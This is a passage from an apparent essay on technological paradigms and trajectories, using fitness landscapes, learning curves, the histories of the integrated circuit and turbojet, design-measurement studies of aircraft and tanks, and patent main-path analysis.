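In Nelson and Winter's model, a firm that keeps searching can go on improving indefinitely. In other models, a firm that searches near its present technique can run out of improvements while a much better technique exists. These models use the idea of a fitness landscape, which comes from population genetics. Every possible design has a position on the landscape, and its height is its performance. Designs that differ in only one respect are neighbours. A firm that changes one thing at a time and accepts only improvements climbs until every neighbouring design is lower. That point is a peak, but there may be higher peaks elsewhere.

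The bicycle makes a good illustration. On the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so riders needed a very large wheel to go fast. The "safety" bicycle of the 1880s had smaller wheels and a chain, which let one turn of the pedals move the rear wheel round more than once. Suppose that designers had scored the four combinations as follows (the scores are invented):

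| | Pedals fixed to the front wheel | Chain to the rear wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Large wheel | 6 | 5 |
| Small wheel | 3 | 9 |

A designer who starts with the large wheel and fixed pedals scores 6. Fitting a chain adds weight and complication for no benefit, and shrinking the wheel makes the machine slow. Either change alone makes the machine worse, so the designer stops at 6, even though making both changes would score 9.

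Researchers who study larger problems often use the NK model. N is the number of elements in a design, each with two possible settings, and K is the number of other elements that affect each one's contribution to the design's score. For each element, the modeller draws a random contribution for every combination of its own setting and the settings of those K others. The design's score is the average of its N contributions. If K is zero, each element's best setting doesn't depend on the others, so a searcher can set them one by one and always reach the best design. As K rises, changing one element alters the contributions of more of the others, and the landscape gets more peaks. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) reports that the most common criterion for calling a landscape rugged is that it has several peaks.

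A landscape in *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) has 16 elements, each of which depends on five others, giving 65,536 possible designs and 296 peaks. The 295 peaks below the best one reach 81% of its score on average, while the average design reaches 60%. A firm on a typical inferior peak has therefore done much better than chance, but it cannot tell from its own experiments that a better design exists, because every small change it tries makes things worse.

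One way out is a long jump, changing many elements at once. *Toward a fitness landscape model of firms' IT-enabled dynamic capabilities* (2019) points out, following the management scholar Daniel Levinthal, that a long jump makes poor use of a firm's past experience and is likely to lower its performance. Changing several things at random on a good bicycle, for example, would probably make it worse.

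How much this applies to engineering depends on how strongly the parts of a design interact. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) notes that changing one small element at a time can work well in some settings but badly where the elements depend heavily on one another. Engineers can also anticipate more than the model allows. As Dosi and Nelson stress, they can calculate, run simulations and argue over drawings. A designer who understood gearing could have drawn the small wheel and the chain together without building either of the bad intermediate machines. But Dosi and Nelson, drawing on Vincenti, also note that inventors end up working beyond what they fully understand and have to learn by trying.

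The relative merits of different designs can also change while engineers are improving them. The safety bicycle's small wheels gave a rough ride until John Boyd Dunlop's air-filled tyres, from 1888, made it much more comfortable.

### Learning curves and the cost of switching

Even an engineer who knows that a better peak exists may find it expensive to get there, because a new design lacks the benefit of past practice. Economists describe that benefit with a learning curve:

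p = αX^β

Here p is the cost of one unit, X is the number of units made (or the effort spent) so far, α is the cost of the first unit, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly cost falls. Each time X doubles, cost falls by the same percentage. If it falls by 20%, β is log₂(0.8), or about −0.322. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936, and many writers call it Wright's law. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the cost of Ford's Model T followed this pattern quite well.

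In a constructed example, engineers have made 16 units of Design A. The first unit cost 100, and unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. Sixteen units is four doublings, so the latest unit cost 100 × 0.8⁴, or about 41. Nobody has made Design B. Its first unit would cost 120, but its unit cost would fall 30% with each doubling, which makes its β about −0.515.

A manager who compares A's cost of 41 with B's 120 will stay with A. Next year A will be cheaper still and B will still cost 120, so anyone who decides by present costs will never start B. But if the firm switched now, its twelfth unit of B would cost about 33.4, while twelve more units of A would lower A's cost only to about 34.2. From then on B would be cheaper, and by the hundredth unit it would cost about 11, compared with about 22 for A.

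Switching is still expensive because each of the first eleven units of B costs more than the unit of A it replaces. The extra spending totals about 218, and later savings do not repay it until about the 43rd unit. A firm that needs only 30 units would spend less by staying with A, even though each new unit of B would be cheaper than a unit of A by then.

Other small changes also make A the right choice. If B's cost fell 25% per doubling instead of 30%, B would not become cheaper than A until the 31st unit. If it fell 20%, as A's does, B would never catch up, because it starts from a higher cost and always has less experience.

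The discount rate matters too, because people value a saving now more than the same saving later. If the firm makes one unit a year and discounts future money at 10% a year, the extra cost of the first eleven units of B is worth about 170 today. All the later savings are worth less than 40 today, even if the firm goes on forever, so it should stay with A. If it made 100 units a year, it would reach the 43rd unit within six months and discounting would hardly matter.

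The example assumes that making more of a product lowers its cost, but the evidence for that is weaker than the curves suggest. Output often grows at a fairly steady rate. If cumulative output X grows in proportion to e^(gt) over time t, and cost falls in proportion to e^(−mt) for unrelated reasons, then cost will be proportional to X^(−m/g). This is a perfect learning curve, even though making the product did nothing to lower its cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that this problem arises in practice, because cumulative output tends to grow so smoothly that the effect of experience is hard to distinguish from a time trend.

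If costs fall mainly with time, for example because suppliers' materials improve, Design B would get cheaper even if nobody worked on it, and the firm would lose little by waiting. Some learning from practice clearly happens. Dosi and Nelson cite the Horndahl steel mill in Sweden, where labour productivity rose by about 2% a year with the same equipment. But in most industries the size of this effect is uncertain, and so is the loss from neglecting an alternative.

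Ford's experience shows how large switching costs can be even for a firm that understands the alternative well. Ford cut the price of the Model T from about $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the 1920s, partly by building machines that could only make parts for that car. When buyers began to prefer newer models, Ford had to stop making the Model T in 1927 and close its assembly lines for about six months to refit them for the Model A. The Model A had the same basic layout as the Model T, so the switch made less of Ford's knowledge obsolete than a change of paradigm normally would.

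A product can persist for reasons other than engineers' accumulated learning. Each new user may make it more useful to the others, as with the telephone, or people may gain by conforming to what is already common, as *The structure of invention* (2016) describes for trading contracts and social institutions.

B's rate of improvement is the hardest number to know. The firm can estimate A's from 16 units, but for B it has only the opinions of people who want to build it. Some of what the firm learned from A might carry over, letting B start further down its learning curve, or B might have a hidden fault. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) treats this as an investor's problem, with competing technologies as assets in a portfolio and a random shock added to each learning curve. Putting all the money into one technology moves it down its curve faster, but leaves the firm exposed if the choice was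 wrong. A firm that makes a few units of B while continuing with A pays some of the switching cost early, but gets an estimate of B's learning rate, which it could not get by comparing 41 with 120.

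## How does a paradigm become established, and how is it replaced?

Switching to a new design is expensive at first, so somebody has to decide which new designs to fund. Dosi thought markets were weak guides to that decision before a field had a paradigm and stronger ones afterward. Buyers can't show a preference for something that nobody sells. In 1957 no customer could buy a complete electronic circuit made from one piece of silicon, so firms had no prices or sales figures to suggest that they should try making one. By the early 1970s a calculator company could compare chips from several suppliers on speed, power use and price, and buy the best. Chip makers could then tell fairly precisely from sales which improvements were worth making.

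### Selection before there is a market

Dosi described the early choice as a series of filters between science and production. Engineers take up only a few of the many techniques that science permits, those that look feasible and suit their training. Managers then ask which of those the firm could make and sell at a profit. Expected profit matters throughout, but the early estimates are guesses because no one yet knows what the product will cost or who will use it. Several very different techniques may pass these filters.

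This gives other influences more room. Firms favour techniques close to their own expertise. Government agencies may pay for research or promise to buy the result. Armed forces often do both, and they care less about price than commercial customers do. Employers may want techniques that save labour or give managers more control over workers, as the historian David Noble argued about automated machine tools. Dosi's example was mechanical engineering around 1900, when conflict between employers and skilled workers favoured techniques that suited Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", in which managers split work into small, timed tasks.

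Dosi held that nobody can predict which paradigm will become established. According to the STEPS Centre, economic and institutional forces influence the selection but do not determine it beforehand.

A list of influences this long could explain almost any outcome after the fact, so the claim needs a case with good records of who chose what, such as the early American semiconductor industry.

### Who chose the integrated circuit

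Slomovic's RAND paper *Anteing Up* (1988), which draws heavily on the economist Richard Levin's history of the industry, reports no evidence that military demand played a significant part in the invention of the transistor itself. The Bell telephone system was a big enough customer to justify the research.

Military buyers had more influence over the choice of material. Most early transistors used germanium, which is easier to purify than silicon and worked better at high frequencies, but germanium devices stop working properly when hot. The armed forces wanted components that would survive heat and radiation, weigh little, use little power and rarely fail. They were also frustrated with valves, and a 1952 study found that valve problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. In the middle and late 1950s the military paid roughly twice as much per device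 as private customers did. Texas Instruments set out to supply these buyers with a silicon transistor, began selling one in 1954 and had no competitor for three years.

Silicon also grows a tough insulating layer of oxide on its surface, an advantage the military had not asked for. By the end of the 1950s, engineers at Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian firm, were using this oxide to make transistors in batches on flat wafers. Their "planar process" later made it practical to put many transistors on one chip. Even so, production of silicon devices did not overtake that of germanium devices until 1966. With only commercial buyers, the industry would probably have stayed with germanium for longer.

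The armed forces were much worse at choosing a technique themselves. They all wanted smaller electronics, and each service backed a different approach:

- The Navy spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Project Tinkertoy, which automated the assembly of small circuits. It worked, but new ways of making transistors had already made it obsolete.
- The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on the Micromodule Program, mainly at RCA, and also tried circuits made from thin films, as did the Navy.
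- The Air Force paid for "molecular electronics", in which a solid block would do the job of a circuit without containing anything that corresponded to the usual separate parts.

None of these programmes led to the integrated circuit, in which all the components of a circuit sit in one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in September 1958 without government money, though he knew the government was interested. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild saw that the planar process could let factories produce what Kilby had made by hand. The Air Force then gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract for silicon circuits, while continuing with molecular electronics.

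Commercial customers were sceptical. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. A missile designer could justify the price, according to JEDEC, the industry's standards body, because the circuits were small and light and used little power. Slomovic gives the sales figures, of which the government's share in the first years is an estimate by the economist John Tilton:

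| Year | Shipments of integrated circuits ($ million) | Bought by the US government ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% |

Government purchases grew almost thirtyfold in six years, yet their share fell because commercial sales went from nothing to nearly $200 million.

It is less clear which agency mattered most. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats an estimate that NASA was buying 60% of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s, and reports that Fairchild shipped about 100,000 for Apollo in 1964 alone. JEDEC says Minuteman II was the largest single consumer by 1965. These claims cannot both be true of 1965, when the whole government bought 72%, so the NASA figure probably describes an earlier year.

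These orders covered the high price of the first units, which otherwise stops a firm from starting on a new design. The average price of an integrated circuit fell from about $50 in 1962 to under $3 in 1968. History of Computer Communications, an online history, describes a sharp debate over whether integrated circuits were the right answer, which continued into 1963 even as the government's volume purchases were bringing costs down steeply. Slomovic adds that progress payments gave firms cash while they worked, and that military users reported in detail how the parts performed. The government also insisted on "second sourcing", which meant that another company had to be able to make the same part. This spread know-how between firms and let a small firm win customers who would not have relied on it alone.

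Noyce, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, estimated that an initial $2 million of government spending had led to about $100 million of research and development, most of it paid for by companies. He sold chips to the military, so he was not a neutral judge, and companies would presumably have done some of that research anyway. But his estimate fits the rest of the record, in which the prospect of orders prompted more effort than the research programmes did.

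The armed forces' demand for small, reliable electronics did not by itself select integrated circuits, because all the approaches that failed had promised the same thing. The military influenced the choice of technique mainly by buying early, at high prices, from whoever had something that worked. A demand-pull economist could still fairly claim this case, since a government order is a form of demand. Computer makers would probably have adopted integrated circuits eventually without the military, but nobody can say how much later.

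Backing several approaches at once was wasteful, but it kept the services from committing entirely to a wrong one. Conesa (1998), in *Organizational Dynamics and the Evolutionary Dilemma between Diversity and Standardization*, examines an American programme that did the opposite. The National Aero-Space Plane programme, which began in the mid-1980s, put five contractors into one team to develop a craft that could take off from a runway and fly into orbit. Critics said that a single team would explore too few designs, and that nobody in the industry would have a reason to criticise the project if it went wrong, because every major company was part of it and there was no rival project. Conesa accepts that the single team raised the risk of missing the best design but thinks it was defensible, because engineers knew so little about engines at the required speeds that they first needed common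 measurements and test facilities. The government cancelled the programme in the 1990s before anyone had built the aircraft.

### The same buyer twenty years later

The military's later experience with chips is a rough test of Dosi's view that ordinary markets take over once a paradigm is in place. In 1960, military and aerospace customers accounted for half the sales of American companies that sold semiconductors on the open market. By 1979 they accounted for about 10%, and makers were designing for computers, cars, calculators and factory equipment. Military chips had to tolerate more heat and radiation than commercial ones and stay in production for the whole life of a weapon, so commercial makers lost interest in them.

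In 1979 the Department of Defense started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to get advanced chips for its own use. The initial budget was about $200 million, and by 1988 the cost was approaching $1 billion. The contractors produced smaller and faster chips, but companies outside the programme were making similar ones with their own money. Intel, which had refused to take part, was about to launch a processor with more than a million transistors. Slomovic found only one system, the F-111D aircraft, that was receiving the programme's chips.

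Military orders worth $4 million in 1962 helped establish a new technique, while hundreds of millions of dollars in the 1980s mostly bought chips that the industry was already learning to make. Dosi's account would predict this difference. A simpler explanation is that firms listen to their biggest customers, and the military had become a small one by then. These explanations are hard to separate, since a successful paradigm usually brings in many new customers.

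### Predicting a failure before it happens

Dosi traced new paradigms partly to unsolved difficulties on the old path, but engineers sometimes start on a new path while the old one is still going well. Constant (1980) explains this with the idea of a presumptive anomaly in *The origins of the turbojet revolution*, a history of how jet engines replaced piston engines and propellers. A presumptive anomaly exists when scientific theory implies that the present technology will fail under some future conditions, or that a radically different one will do much better. Kuhn's anomalies, by contrast, appear in results that researchers already have.

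In the 1930s the piston engine was not failing. Designers kept making aircraft faster, and between the late 1930s and 1945 Rolls-Royce roughly doubled the power of its Merlin engine. Aerodynamic theory nevertheless implied a limit. The tip of a propeller moves forward with the aircraft as well as round in a circle, so its speed through the air is

v = √(V² + (πnD)²)

where V is the aircraft's speed, n the number of turns per second and D the propeller's diameter. Suppose that a propeller 3.2 metres across turns 1,400 times a minute. Rotation alone moves the tip at about 235 metres per second. If the aircraft flies at 150 metres per second (540 km/h), the tip moves at about 278. That is safely below the speed of sound, which at 6,000 metres is about 316. At 225 metres per second (810 km/h) the tip moves at about 325 and is supersonic. Shock waves form on the blades, and much of the engine's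 power goes into drag on the propeller instead of thrust.

Flying faster also takes more power. At a given height, the power needed to overcome drag rises roughly with the cube of speed, so flying 1.5 times as fast takes about 3.4 times the power. A piston engine that much more powerful would be far heavier.

A jet engine pushes an aircraft forward without a propeller. It compresses air and burns fuel in it, and the hot gas drives a turbine that turns the compressor, then rushes out of the back. Earlier gas turbines had been disappointing because the compressor used up nearly all the turbine's power. In 1926 A. A. Griffith, a British government scientist, argued that compressor and turbine blades shaped like wings would waste much less. There were therefore theoretical reasons to expect that the propeller would fail at high speed and that the jet engine could replace it.

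Constant credits the turbojet to four men who knew the new aerodynamics and had not made their careers in piston engines. Frank Whittle was a Royal Air Force officer, Hans von Ohain a physicist at Göttingen, Herbert Wagner an aircraft engineer at Junkers, and Helmut Schelp an official in the German air ministry.

Pomeroy writes in *Jet Man*, a review of a biography of Whittle, that the established engine makers, who had vested interests, ignored Whittle's ideas, and that the Air Ministry rejected them almost out of hand from late 1929. These interests may well have mattered, but doubt was also reasonable in 1929, because turbine blades made from the available alloys would not have lasted long in the heat.

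Even engineers who accepted the theory disagreed about the design. Hayne Constant, a British government engineer (not the historian), persuaded the Aeronautical Research Council in 1937 to support a gas-turbine programme with the electrical company Metropolitan-Vickers. According to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, he thought Whittle's engine suitable only for short-range fighters at high altitude. He was largely right for some years, as early jets burned so much fuel that airlines kept ordering piston airliners well into the 1950s.

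Presumptive anomaly partly answers Kupfer's objection that Dosi's theory does not explain why the exclusion effect would weaken. People in a neighbouring science can calculate the limits of a technology without sharing the beliefs of those who build it. But such calculations can be wrong. In the mid-1980s Ian Ross, the president of Bell Labs, reasoned from the electric field silicon can withstand that transistor dimensions could not go much below a tenth of a micron. He put the ultimate limit at about a billion components on a chip. Slomovic, who quotes him, remarks that a well-defined limit gives people an incentive to get round it. Chip makers passed both figures within about twenty years while still using silicon.

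The propeller's limit is easy to call a presumptive anomaly now because jet aircraft went on to fly faster, but an engineer at the time would have had no certain way to tell a limit like Whittle's from one like Ross's.

### New firms, old firms and concentration

Dosi expected new firms to do much of the early work on a new paradigm. An established firm has staff and machines that suit the old technique, and a profitable product that the new paradigm would compete with. A new firm has no such business to protect, and its people usually bring knowledge from earlier jobs. Gordon Teal had grown semiconductor crystals at Bell Labs before he joined Texas Instruments and led its work on the silicon transistor. Fairchild's founders had left a laboratory run by William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, and one of them, Robert Noyce, later left Fairchild to help found Intel. AT&T also licensed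 its transistor patents widely, partly because it faced an antitrust case.

The valve companies entered the transistor business early and lost ground later, as the industry moved to silicon and then to integrated circuits. The lists of leading producers in Slomovic show that five of the ten leading American transistor makers in 1955 had been major valve makers: General Electric, RCA, Sylvania, Philco and Westinghouse. Of these five, only RCA was among the ten leading sellers of integrated circuits in 1975.

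Dosi also expected a few large firms to dominate as a paradigm matured. Once producers agree on what the product is, they compete more on cost, which favours the firm that has produced the most. For one kind of memory chip, the price per bit fell by about a third each time cumulative output doubled. The rising cost of factories also kept many newcomers out. By 1988 a first-rate memory chip plant cost about $200 million.

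Even so, the chip industry was slow to concentrate. Levin called the American industry only moderately concentrated, and half of the ten leading sellers of integrated circuits in 1975 had not been among the ten leading semiconductor firms of 1965. A new generation of chips appeared every two or three years, giving newcomers a chance to overtake. These rankings exaggerate the turnover, since they omit companies that made chips for their own use, such as IBM. IBM had turned down integrated circuits for the System/360, but by the early 1980s it was the world's largest producer of them. Being late did it little harm, because it already had customers for its computers and could afford to learn. Only manufacturing eventually became extremely concentrated. By the early 2020s TSMC, Samsung and Intel made nearly all the most advanced processors, while many firms still designed chips.

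Jet engines only partly fit the idea that incumbents miss a new paradigm. Outsiders proposed them, but established engine makers did most of the work of making them reliable and producing them in quantity. The first jet engine built in the thousands, the Jumo 004, came from Junkers' engine division. In Britain, Whittle's small company, Power Jets, at first worked with Rover, a car maker with little experience of aircraft engines, and made slow progress. Rolls-Royce, the country's leading maker of piston aero-engines, took over from Rover in 1943. The Gloster Meteor, Britain's first jet fighter, entered service the following year with Rolls-Royce engines based on Whittle's design. The government nationalised Power Jets in 1944, and Rolls-Royce became one of the world's largest makers of jet engines.

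Much of what Rolls-Royce knew still applied. High-altitude piston engines had superchargers, which are compressors that force extra air into the cylinders. The compressor in Whittle's engine worked on the same principle. The firm also knew how to test an engine until it broke and how to make precise, heat-resistant parts, and it was selling to the same air force. Valve makers could reuse much less of their knowledge for transistors. How well an incumbent copes with a new paradigm seems to depend a good deal on how much of its knowledge still applies.

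But useful knowledge did not guarantee success. Pratt & Whitney and Wright were the two leading American makers of large piston aero-engines. During the war, the US government had both concentrate on piston engines and gave Whittle's design to General Electric, which had experience with turbines. Afterwards, both companies made British jet engines under licence to catch up. Pratt & Whitney also spent heavily on a turbine laboratory and developed the J57, which powered the B-52 bomber and, in a civil version, the Boeing 707. Wright put much of its effort into improving its largest piston engine. The improved engine went into the last long-range piston airliners, which airlines stopped ordering around the time the 707 entered service in 1958.

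## Do measured technologies follow ordered trajectories?

Most of the evidence so far has come from histories of particular inventions, such as the transistor and the turbojet. Anyone who knows how an invention turned out can easily make its history look like a path, so economists have also tried to measure trajectories. Some track the characteristics of many products over time. Others trace patent citations to find the line of work that most later inventors built on.

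If Dosi was right, designs should stay within a small part of the range customers might want, move in a fairly steady direction for years, and change direction when a new paradigm arrives.

### What designers change and what users get

In 1984, the economists Paolo Saviotti and Stanley Metcalfe proposed a way to record products for this purpose. They separated a product's technical characteristics, which designers can alter directly, from its service characteristics, which users care about. A car's engine, suspension and weight are technical characteristics, while its speed, comfort and reliability are service characteristics.

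Castaldi, Fontana and Nuvolari (2009), in *‘Chariots of fire’*, stress that one technical characteristic usually affects several services. A more powerful engine makes a car faster but burns more fuel, which may shorten its range. An analyst who plots only speed can't tell whether designers have improved the trade-off between speed and range or only moved along it.

### Airliners and helicopters

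Frenken and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, examined whether each new passenger aircraft was a scaled version of an earlier one, larger or smaller but with much the same proportions. They collected six measurements for each of 143 aircraft from all countries. Three were technical characteristics (engine power, wingspan and fuselage length) and three were service characteristics (take-off weight, speed and range).

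For each aircraft they divided every measurement by every other, which gives 30 ratios. The DC-3, for example, had 1,636 kilowatts of engine power and a wingspan of 28.96 metres, so one of its ratios is about 56.5. They then turned each ratio into a share of the total and measured how far the shares p₁, p₂, … of an earlier aircraft were from the shares q₁, q₂, … of a later one:

I = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ)

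For example, a box 2 metres long and 1 metre wide has two ratios, 2 and 0.5, whose shares of their total are 0.8 and 0.2. A box of 4 metres by 2 has the same shares, so the distance between the two boxes is zero. A box of 2 metres by 2 has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, so its distance from the first box is about 0.32.

Frenken and Leydesdorff compared each aircraft with those introduced in the five years before and after it, to see how far it had kept the proportions of earlier aircraft and how far later designers had kept its own. A ten-year window led to the same conclusions.

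They found that designs converged in two waves. Before the late 1930s, designs varied widely and included biplanes, seaplanes and single-engined aircraft. Designers then settled on a common set of proportions for large piston airliners. The DC-4 of 1942 had an average distance of only 0.024 from the aircraft that followed it, and the DC-6 of 1951 only 0.029 from those that came before it. Proportions diverged again when jets arrived, then converged in the 1980s and 1990s around the twin-engined jet.

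Each time, the designs that later aircraft resembled most came about 15 years before the designs that most resembled earlier aircraft. After the Boeing 707 of 1957, the industry took about 30 years to converge. Frenken and Leydesdorff attribute the delay partly to competition from the old paradigm, since firms that were good at propeller aircraft kept improving them.

The most famous aircraft, the DC-3 and the 707, changed the direction of their own makers, but the industry's later designs were closer to reworked versions, the four-engined DC-4 and the twin-engined Boeing 767.

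Frenken and Leydesdorff looked for turning points within a firm using a measure of distance between designs. Unlike distance on a map, this measure can make a detour shorter than the direct route. They counted an aircraft as a turning point if the distance from an older design to a newer one was shorter by way of that aircraft. By this test, Boeing's 307 of 1938 was a break from Boeing's own earlier airliner, the 247. When they replaced the 247 with the Douglas DC-3, the break disappeared. Boeing seems to have dropped its own proportions and adopted Douglas's within two years of the DC-3's arrival. Douglas did much the same after Boeing's 707. Firms that had been on different paths thus came to share one, as the theory predicts.

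The exact figures deserve less confidence because the measure depends on the choice of units. For the DC-3, two of the 30 ratios (weight to length and weight to wingspan) make up about 74% of the total because its weight in kilograms is a large number. In tonnes, the same two ratios would make up less than 1%, and the distances between aircraft would change too. The two waves do match what aviation historians had already described, which is somewhat reassuring.

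Helicopters fit the theory less well. Frenken and Leydesdorff applied the same method to 180 helicopters from 1940 to 1996, using rotor diameter in place of wingspan, and found no clear waves. From the 1960s, designs drifted slowly towards two turbine engines and a single main rotor. They attribute this to firms selling far fewer helicopters than airliners, which gave them less to gain from repeating a design. Users also wanted helicopters for very different jobs, from ambulance flights to supplying oil rigs.

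### Tanks

Castaldi and colleagues studied 262 tanks that France, Germany, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States designed between 1915 and 1945. Tanks are a useful case because governments were the only buyers and armies disagreed about what tanks were for. French, British and American commanders mostly saw a tank as a mobile gun to support infantry, while the German general Heinz Guderian wanted fast tanks to lead an attack.

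They had six measurements for each model: weight, road speed, range, engine power, armour thickness and gun calibre. Principal component analysis let them reduce these to a few combined scores that keep as much as possible of the variation between tanks. Since heavy tanks usually have thick armour, big guns and powerful engines, one score can stand for all four. Castaldi and colleagues called it battlefield capability, and it accounted for 53% of the variation. A second score, made up mainly of speed and range, stood for mobility and accounted for 28%. These are some of the wartime results, where zero is roughly the average for tanks built in more than a handful of copies:

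| Tank | Battlefield capability | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| T-60 (Soviet Union, 1941) | −1.19 | 4.28 |
| M4 Sherman (United States, 1942) | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| T-34/76 (Soviet Union, 1940) | 1.81 | 1.39 |
| Cromwell (Britain, 1943) | 2.49 | 1.89 |
| Panther (Germany, 1942) | 2.94 | 0.19 |
| Tiger (Germany, 1942) | 3.48 | −1.28 |

Tanks of the First World War had top speeds below 10 kilometres an hour. Designers concentrated on mobility in the 1920s and on armour and guns in the 1930s. During the Second World War, many new models improved on both scores at once. All five countries followed roughly this path, and their designs overlapped a great deal. British forces in North Africa used a rule of thumb that they needed at least three tanks for every two German ones, but the average scores for 1940 to 1945 show no general German superiority. The only difference found between countries was that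 Soviet tanks were more mobile than German ones, and it disappeared under a stricter statistical test.

Castaldi and colleagues infer that military doctrine had relatively little influence on how engineers designed tanks, though it affected how armies used them. That is plausible, but the test could easily have missed real differences, since some countries contributed few models in those years (the Soviet Union only 13). The designs could also overlap without a shared paradigm, because rivals copied and countered one another. Soviet engineers copied a British tank, the Vickers 6-ton, armies took apart the tanks they captured, and each side needed guns that could get through the other's armour.

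Tank designs also became more varied over time as designers began to specialise in light, medium and heavy models. Castaldi and colleagues note that this counts against convergence on a dominant design. Dosi allowed for variety within a trajectory, so this doesn't contradict him, but it makes a trajectory harder to distinguish from ordinary improvement in several directions.

The scores can also mislead about quality. The Cromwell has one of the best combinations in the table, yet historians don't usually rate it as an especially effective tank, because its armour was not sloped. Sloped armour deflects shells better, but Castaldi and colleagues could not include it because it was recorded for too few models. They also had to leave out reliability, which mattered a great deal to the crews.

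### Does the pattern turn up everywhere?

Dosi and Nelson say that ordered patterns have generally turned up "whenever the analyst bothered to plot" a technology over time, as with airliners, steelmaking and microchips. They concede that researchers have studied trajectories in production processes much less than those in products.

The airliners and tanks support a more modest version of the claim. Rival makers' designs came to resemble one another and kept to a recognisable direction for a decade or more. The evidence on helicopters is mixed. Dosi and Nelson list them among their examples, citing work by Saviotti and Alan Trickett, but Frenken and Leydesdorff used an updated version of data from the same line of work and found only a slow drift. Whether helicopters follow a trajectory therefore depends on the method and on how much order one requires.

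"Whenever" also covers fairly few cases. In 2009 Castaldi and colleagues could list fewer than ten technologies, including motorcycles, cameras and steam engines, that researchers had studied with Saviotti and Metcalfe's approach. Most of these are machines with well-documented measurements. By contrast, no yearbook gives standard measurements for surgical techniques, so a technology that changes in a disorderly way, or in ways that are hard to measure, is less likely to be plotted.

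Unsuccessful designs raise a more serious problem. Suppose engineers sketch 100 aircraft, spread evenly over every combination of speed and range, and airlines order only the 15 in the middle. A yearbook of aircraft in service will list only those 15, and they will form a narrow cluster when plotted, even though the engineers explored the whole space. Dosi's exclusion effect is about what engineers fail to think of, but from a plot of finished products we can't tell whether engineers never thought of the missing designs or buyers turned them down.

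The two studies do contain some failures. The aircraft include Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and many pre-war layouts that died out. Castaldi and colleagues calculated their statistical weights only from tanks built in more than five copies, but then scored the rarer models too. Three giant tanks, the German Maus and E-100 and the American T28, lay far from the rest, so some engineers had gone well outside the usual range. But the data include only designs that someone at least started to build, and most ideas never get that far.

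Some of the clustering would appear without any paradigm, because a heavier aircraft needs more lift and power whatever its designers believe. The change from propellers to jets is better evidence for Dosi. The laws of flight stayed the same, but designers adopted swept wings, which could be shorter for a given fuselage length, and the usual proportions changed. That is what one would expect if engineers' knowledge, as well as physics, had kept the old proportions stable.

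### Counting the routes through a set of patents

Products show only the results of engineers' work, but a patent also describes the problem the inventor was trying to solve and cites earlier inventions. When one patent cites another, researchers usually assume that some knowledge passed from the earlier patent to the later one. Thousands of these citations form a network, and the main path is the chain of citations through which most of the connections between early and late patents run.

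Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian introduced the method, called main path analysis, in 1989, and tried it on scientific papers about DNA. A small invented network is enough to show how it works. Take seven patents, A to G, with knowledge flowing A→C, B→C, B→G, C→D, C→E, G→E, D→F and E→F. A and B cite nothing earlier, and nothing later cites F. There are five routes from the start of the network to F:

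- A→C→D→F
- A→C→E→F
- B→C→D→F
- B→C→E→F
- B→G→E→F

The next step is to count how many of the five routes use each link.

| Link | Routes that use it |
|---|---|
| A→C | 2 |
| B→C | 2 |
| B→G | 1 |
| C→D | 2 |
| C→E | 2 |
| G→E | 1 |
| D→F | 2 |
| E→F | 3 |

Each route's score is the sum of the counts on its links. The two routes through C and E score 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, the two through C and D score 6, and the route through G scores 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The main path therefore runs through C and E. It leaves out D and G, although E cites G directly. The count would be the same whether G was a trivial detail or the idea that made E work.

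The result also depends heavily on which patents the researcher includes, because researchers normally count only citations between patents in their own sample. If G cited three more early patents, X, Y and Z, there would be eight routes to F, of which four would use G→E and six would use E→F. The route from X through G and E would score 1 + 4 + 6 = 11, while the routes through C and E would score 2 + 2 + 6 = 10. The main path would now include G and drop C, though neither patent had changed.

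### Fuel cells, data networks and telephone switches

In 2007, Bart Verspagen applied the method to patents on fuel cells, which generate electricity from a chemical reaction. He took the highest-scoring path to be the technological trajectory. According to Martinelli, the patents on his paths let him trace the decline of some lines of work and the emergence of others, such as metal-air batteries.

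In 2009 Roberto Fontana, Alessandro Nuvolari and Verspagen applied it to the standards that let computers in a building exchange data. They found bottlenecks, where one unsolved problem could slow progress in the whole system. They also found that a patent with few citations could sit at an important junction, which a citation count would miss. So the method can find some patents with few citations, even though it drops others like G.

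Martinelli's study of telephone switches is much more detailed. She selected US patents by technical class and added the patents they cited, for a total of 6,214 patents from 1924 to 2003 with 20,848 citations between them. She calculated the main path six times, using all the patents up to 1979, 1984, 1989, 1994, 1999 and 2003 in turn. If the path mostly grows longer as new patents are added, engineers are building on the same line of work, but if a large part of it drops out, that line of work may have changed.

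Up to 1994 the path mostly grew. Its early patents were about making fully electronic switches reliable, and especially about avoiding blocking, which happens when a switch has no free slot for a call. Later ones were about letting a switch grow or shrink with demand. In the 1980s companies wanted to send computer data over the telephone network, and the engineers on the main path tried to fit this into the switches they already had.

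These switches used circuit switching, which keeps a connection open between two callers for the whole call, even during silences. Computer engineers had developed packet switching, which splits information into small addressed pieces that share the line with other traffic. Telephone engineers knew about packet switching, but a patent filed in 1985 described the older circuit switching as "preferred for both voice and data communications", and several other patents on the path contained similar statements.

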